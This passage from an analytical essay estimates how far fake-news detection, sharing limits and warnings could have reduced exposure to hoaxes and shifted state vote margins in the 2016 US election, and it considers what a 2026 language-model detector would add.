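| Halfway through a story's exposure | 80% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| After seven hours | 80% | 32% | 80% | 20% |
| After 15 hours | 80% | 14% | 80% | 9% |
| After three days | 80% | 5% | 80% | 3% |

The first row covers only exposure to copies. The seven-hour and 15-hour rows use the first-day tweets that Monti and colleagues measured. The last row uses the estimate that false information gets 95% of its views within a day. A detector that is slightly less accurate but several hours faster would usually prevent more exposure.

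Multiplying averages can mislead, because the stories that are easiest to catch may also be caught earliest. Suppose half of all exposure is to copies, and the detector catches 95% of these before anyone sees them. The other half is to new hoaxes, and it catches 65% of these, but only after everyone has seen them. The averages are still 80% and 50%, but the platform prevents 38% of the exposure instead of 32%.

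The formula also covers only the platform that acts. By Allcott and Gentzkow's figures, 42% of visits to fake news sites came from social media. If every social network had achieved the 32% reduction, total visits to these sites would have fallen by about 13%. The reduction would have been larger for headlines that people saw in a feed without clicking.

### From exposure to votes

Allcott and Gentzkow's main estimate was 0.69 net pro-Trump stories per adult. If each story was as persuasive as one television advertisement, which has an effect of about 0.02 percentage points, the stories together raised Trump's margin by about 0.014 points, measured as a share of adults. On the same measure, he won Michigan by about 0.14 points, Pennsylvania by 0.44 and Wisconsin by 0.51. Preventing 32% of the exposure would have reduced his margin by less than 0.005 points.

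The next table converts this to votes. It also includes a much larger effect, which assumes each story was as persuasive as 50 advertisements, more than the 36 required for the stories to have decided the election.

| State | Trump's margin | One advertisement per story: gained by the stories | Undone by detection | 50 advertisements per story: gained by the stories | Undone by detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
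| Michigan | 10,704 | 1,100 | 350 | 54,000 | 17,000 |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 1,400 | 450 | 71,000 | 23,000 |
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 600 | 200 | 31,000 | 10,000 |

If the stories had the smaller effect, detection would not have changed the result. It could at most have cancelled that effect, so even a perfect detector would have recovered only about 600 votes in Wisconsin.

If the larger effect is correct, Trump would have lost all three states, and the election, without fake news. The detector would have reversed only Michigan, so he would still have won. A 32% reduction in exposure would have reversed all three states only if each story had been as persuasive as about 113 advertisements (36 / 0.32), that is, if it had won over about one in 44 of the people who saw it and would not otherwise have voted for Trump. Stories would therefore have had to be much more persuasive for detection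 to change the result than for fake news to have changed it.

This calculation overstates the detector's effect because it treats every prevented exposure as equally useful. Someone who would have read 90 articles from untrustworthy sites would still have read about 60, and was probably voting for Trump anyway. Another item would also replace each removed article in the feed. If a Trump supporter sees a true but hostile article about Clinton instead of a hoax, removing the hoax changes only the difference between the two articles' effects.

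### Measures that don't need a detector

Platforms could also have reduced exposure without judging any story. Grinberg and colleagues simulated a limit of 20 political links per Twitter user per day. When a user went over the limit, they kept a random 20 of that day's links.

The limit removed 32.1% of the links to fake news sites that the panel posted. Nearly all of the reduction came from the 1% of members who shared the most political links, and the other 99% lost only about 1% of their political links. This figure is close to the 32% above only by coincidence, since the simulation measures links posted and the formula estimates exposure.

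In the simulation, the limit also removed 13.2% of the links to other sites. The panel posted 89,875 political links, 6.7% of them to fake news sites, so the limit would have removed about 1,900 fake news links and 11,000 others, or nearly six for every fake one. Losing those 11,000 might not matter much, since many would have come from people who had already posted dozens of political links that day. But the simulation assumes that heavy sharers wouldn't open second accounts, and the limit would do little against a hoax like the Pope story if many people each shared it once.

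In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022) adapted a model of infectious disease to 10.5 million tweets from misinformation events during the 2020 election. They found that the usual measures were unlikely to work well alone, but that combining them could reduce misinformation substantially.

One reason is that slowing a story gives a detector more time. Suppose a prompt before sharing cuts a story's total exposure by 24% and slows it enough that 70% of the remaining exposure, instead of 50%, is still to come when the detector flags it. With the other values unchanged, the two measures together prevent about 58% of the original exposure, compared with 32% for the detector alone. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model described spread on Twitter, not votes.

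In *How to model fake news*, Brody and Meier (2018) built two mathematical models of elections, one with a single representative voter and one with many individual voters. In their simulations, voters merely knowing that fake news might be in circulation substantially reduced its impact.

For example, suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that Clinton is hiding a crime. A damaging report has a 40% chance of appearing if she is and a 10% chance if she isn't. A voter who trusts every report should raise the 10% to about 31% on seeing one. Now suppose the voter knows that there is also a 25% chance of a fabricated report, whether or not she is guilty. The chances of a damaging report appearing rise to 65% and 35%, and the voter should move only to about 17%. If the report is fabricated, it misleads this voter by 7 percentage points instead of 21.

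Real people may not adjust as neatly as the wary voter in the calculation, and the general warning that Clayton and colleagues tested also made people doubt true headlines. The wary voter likewise learns less from a genuine report. Still, a warning takes almost no resources and can cover a hoax that nobody has checked, so it would have been a sensible addition in 2016.

### What a detector of false articles would have missed

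Some of the material that may have hurt Clinton most was outside the reach of any such detector:

- **The hacked emails** were authentic, so a program that checked them against the evidence should have passed them. Jamieson's case that they decided the election doesn't depend on fabricated stories at all.
- **Politicians' false statements** reached voters through speeches, debates and accurate news reports of what the politicians had said.
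- **Slanted reports** often contained nothing false that a program could isolate.
- **Targeted advertisements**, including those that discouraged voting, were mostly not news articles, and only the people Facebook showed them to could see them.

Many popular items fell between the categories. Conservative 101 claimed that Tom Hanks backed Trump and quoted a real interview in which he said that America was going to be fine. *Did the Pope Endorse Trump?* explains that Hanks meant the country would survive a Trump presidency, and that he had raised money for Clinton. A program that checked only the quotation would have classified it as genuine.

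A Macedonian site's false quotation from Clinton was also based on a real remark. The site claimed she had said that she would like to see people like Trump run for office because they were honest and couldn't be bought, and the story drew over 481,000 engagements. According to Hot Air's *How Macedonia became a global hub for pro-Trump misinformation* (2016), a repost of BuzzFeed's reporting, leaked emails showed that she had told Goldman Sachs she wanted more successful business people in politics, without mentioning Trump. A detector could have caught the false quotation, but only by finding the speech and comparing the wording. Readers might then have read accurate articles about the speech instead, and some voters disliked the speech too.

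### What wrong flags could have cost

If Facebook had demoted everything the detector flagged in the earlier example of a million political links, it would have demoted more than seven genuine links for every fake one. Human review would have avoided most of these mistakes, but the delay would have let more people see the hoaxes.

Most of Bozarth and Budak's classifiers were more likely to flag a credible article if it was about a scandal, so a similar detector running in late October 2016 might have flagged accurate reports that the FBI was reviewing newly found emails connected with Clinton. Hiding those reports would have kept voters from learning something true and important in the last days of the campaign.

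Those mistakes could have changed votes too. A detector that wrongly flagged right-leaning mainstream sites more often than left-leaning ones, as most of those classifiers did, might have helped Clinton partly by hiding accurate articles that favoured Trump. If that had won her Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, detection would have changed the result, but for a reason that few people who make that claim would want to defend. Her opponents would have had a fair complaint about the election.

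Facebook could have avoided most of these problems by starting with detecting exact copies of refuted hoaxes. That would have missed new hoaxes, but it would have caught the biggest hoax of the campaign with hardly any risk to honest publishers.

### What a detector of 2026 would add

A detector built in 2026 would improve the first two quantities in the formula. A language model that searches the web can recognise a reworded copy of a refuted story, and it can compare the Hanks headline with the full interview. It might also have done well on the Denver Guardian story, because within minutes it could have searched for the supposed newspaper's earlier articles, a police statement and reports by other Denver outlets. Finding none would have justified holding the story back from wide circulation while someone checked it by phone, though it wouldn't have proved the story false.

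Suppose such a detector caught the stories that made up 90% of all exposure, when only 10% of that exposure had occurred. With the same 80% cut in views, the platform would have prevented about 65% of all exposure, twice as much as in the previous estimate. If each story was as persuasive as one advertisement, that amounts to about 400 votes in Wisconsin.

If each was as persuasive as 50, the better detector would have undone about 35,000 votes in Michigan, 46,000 in Pennsylvania and 20,000 in Wisconsin. Clinton would then have won Michigan and, barely, Pennsylvania, while Trump would have narrowly kept Wisconsin and carried states with exactly the 270 electors he needed. The inputs are far too rough to settle differences of two or three thousand votes, so under that assumption the detector might or might not have changed who became president.

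The comparison also makes the modern detector look too effective, because it assumes that the hoaxers still have only 2016 tools. With 2026 tools, they could have written hundreds of versions of each story, given the Denver Guardian a convincing archive and built fake local news sites to confirm its report. Being able to fake coverage so easily would make it easier to fool a detector that treats missing coverage as a warning sign.

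Better detection software also would not have ensured that platforms used it. X used language models to write notes throughout the 2026 midterm campaign, but most of the election falsehoods that NewsGuard checked on X had no note. In 2016 Facebook apologised for the Kelly hoax and then left it in people's feeds. A better detector would have correctly flagged more false stories for Facebook to act on, but it would also have given Facebook more of the politically awkward choices it was already avoiding.
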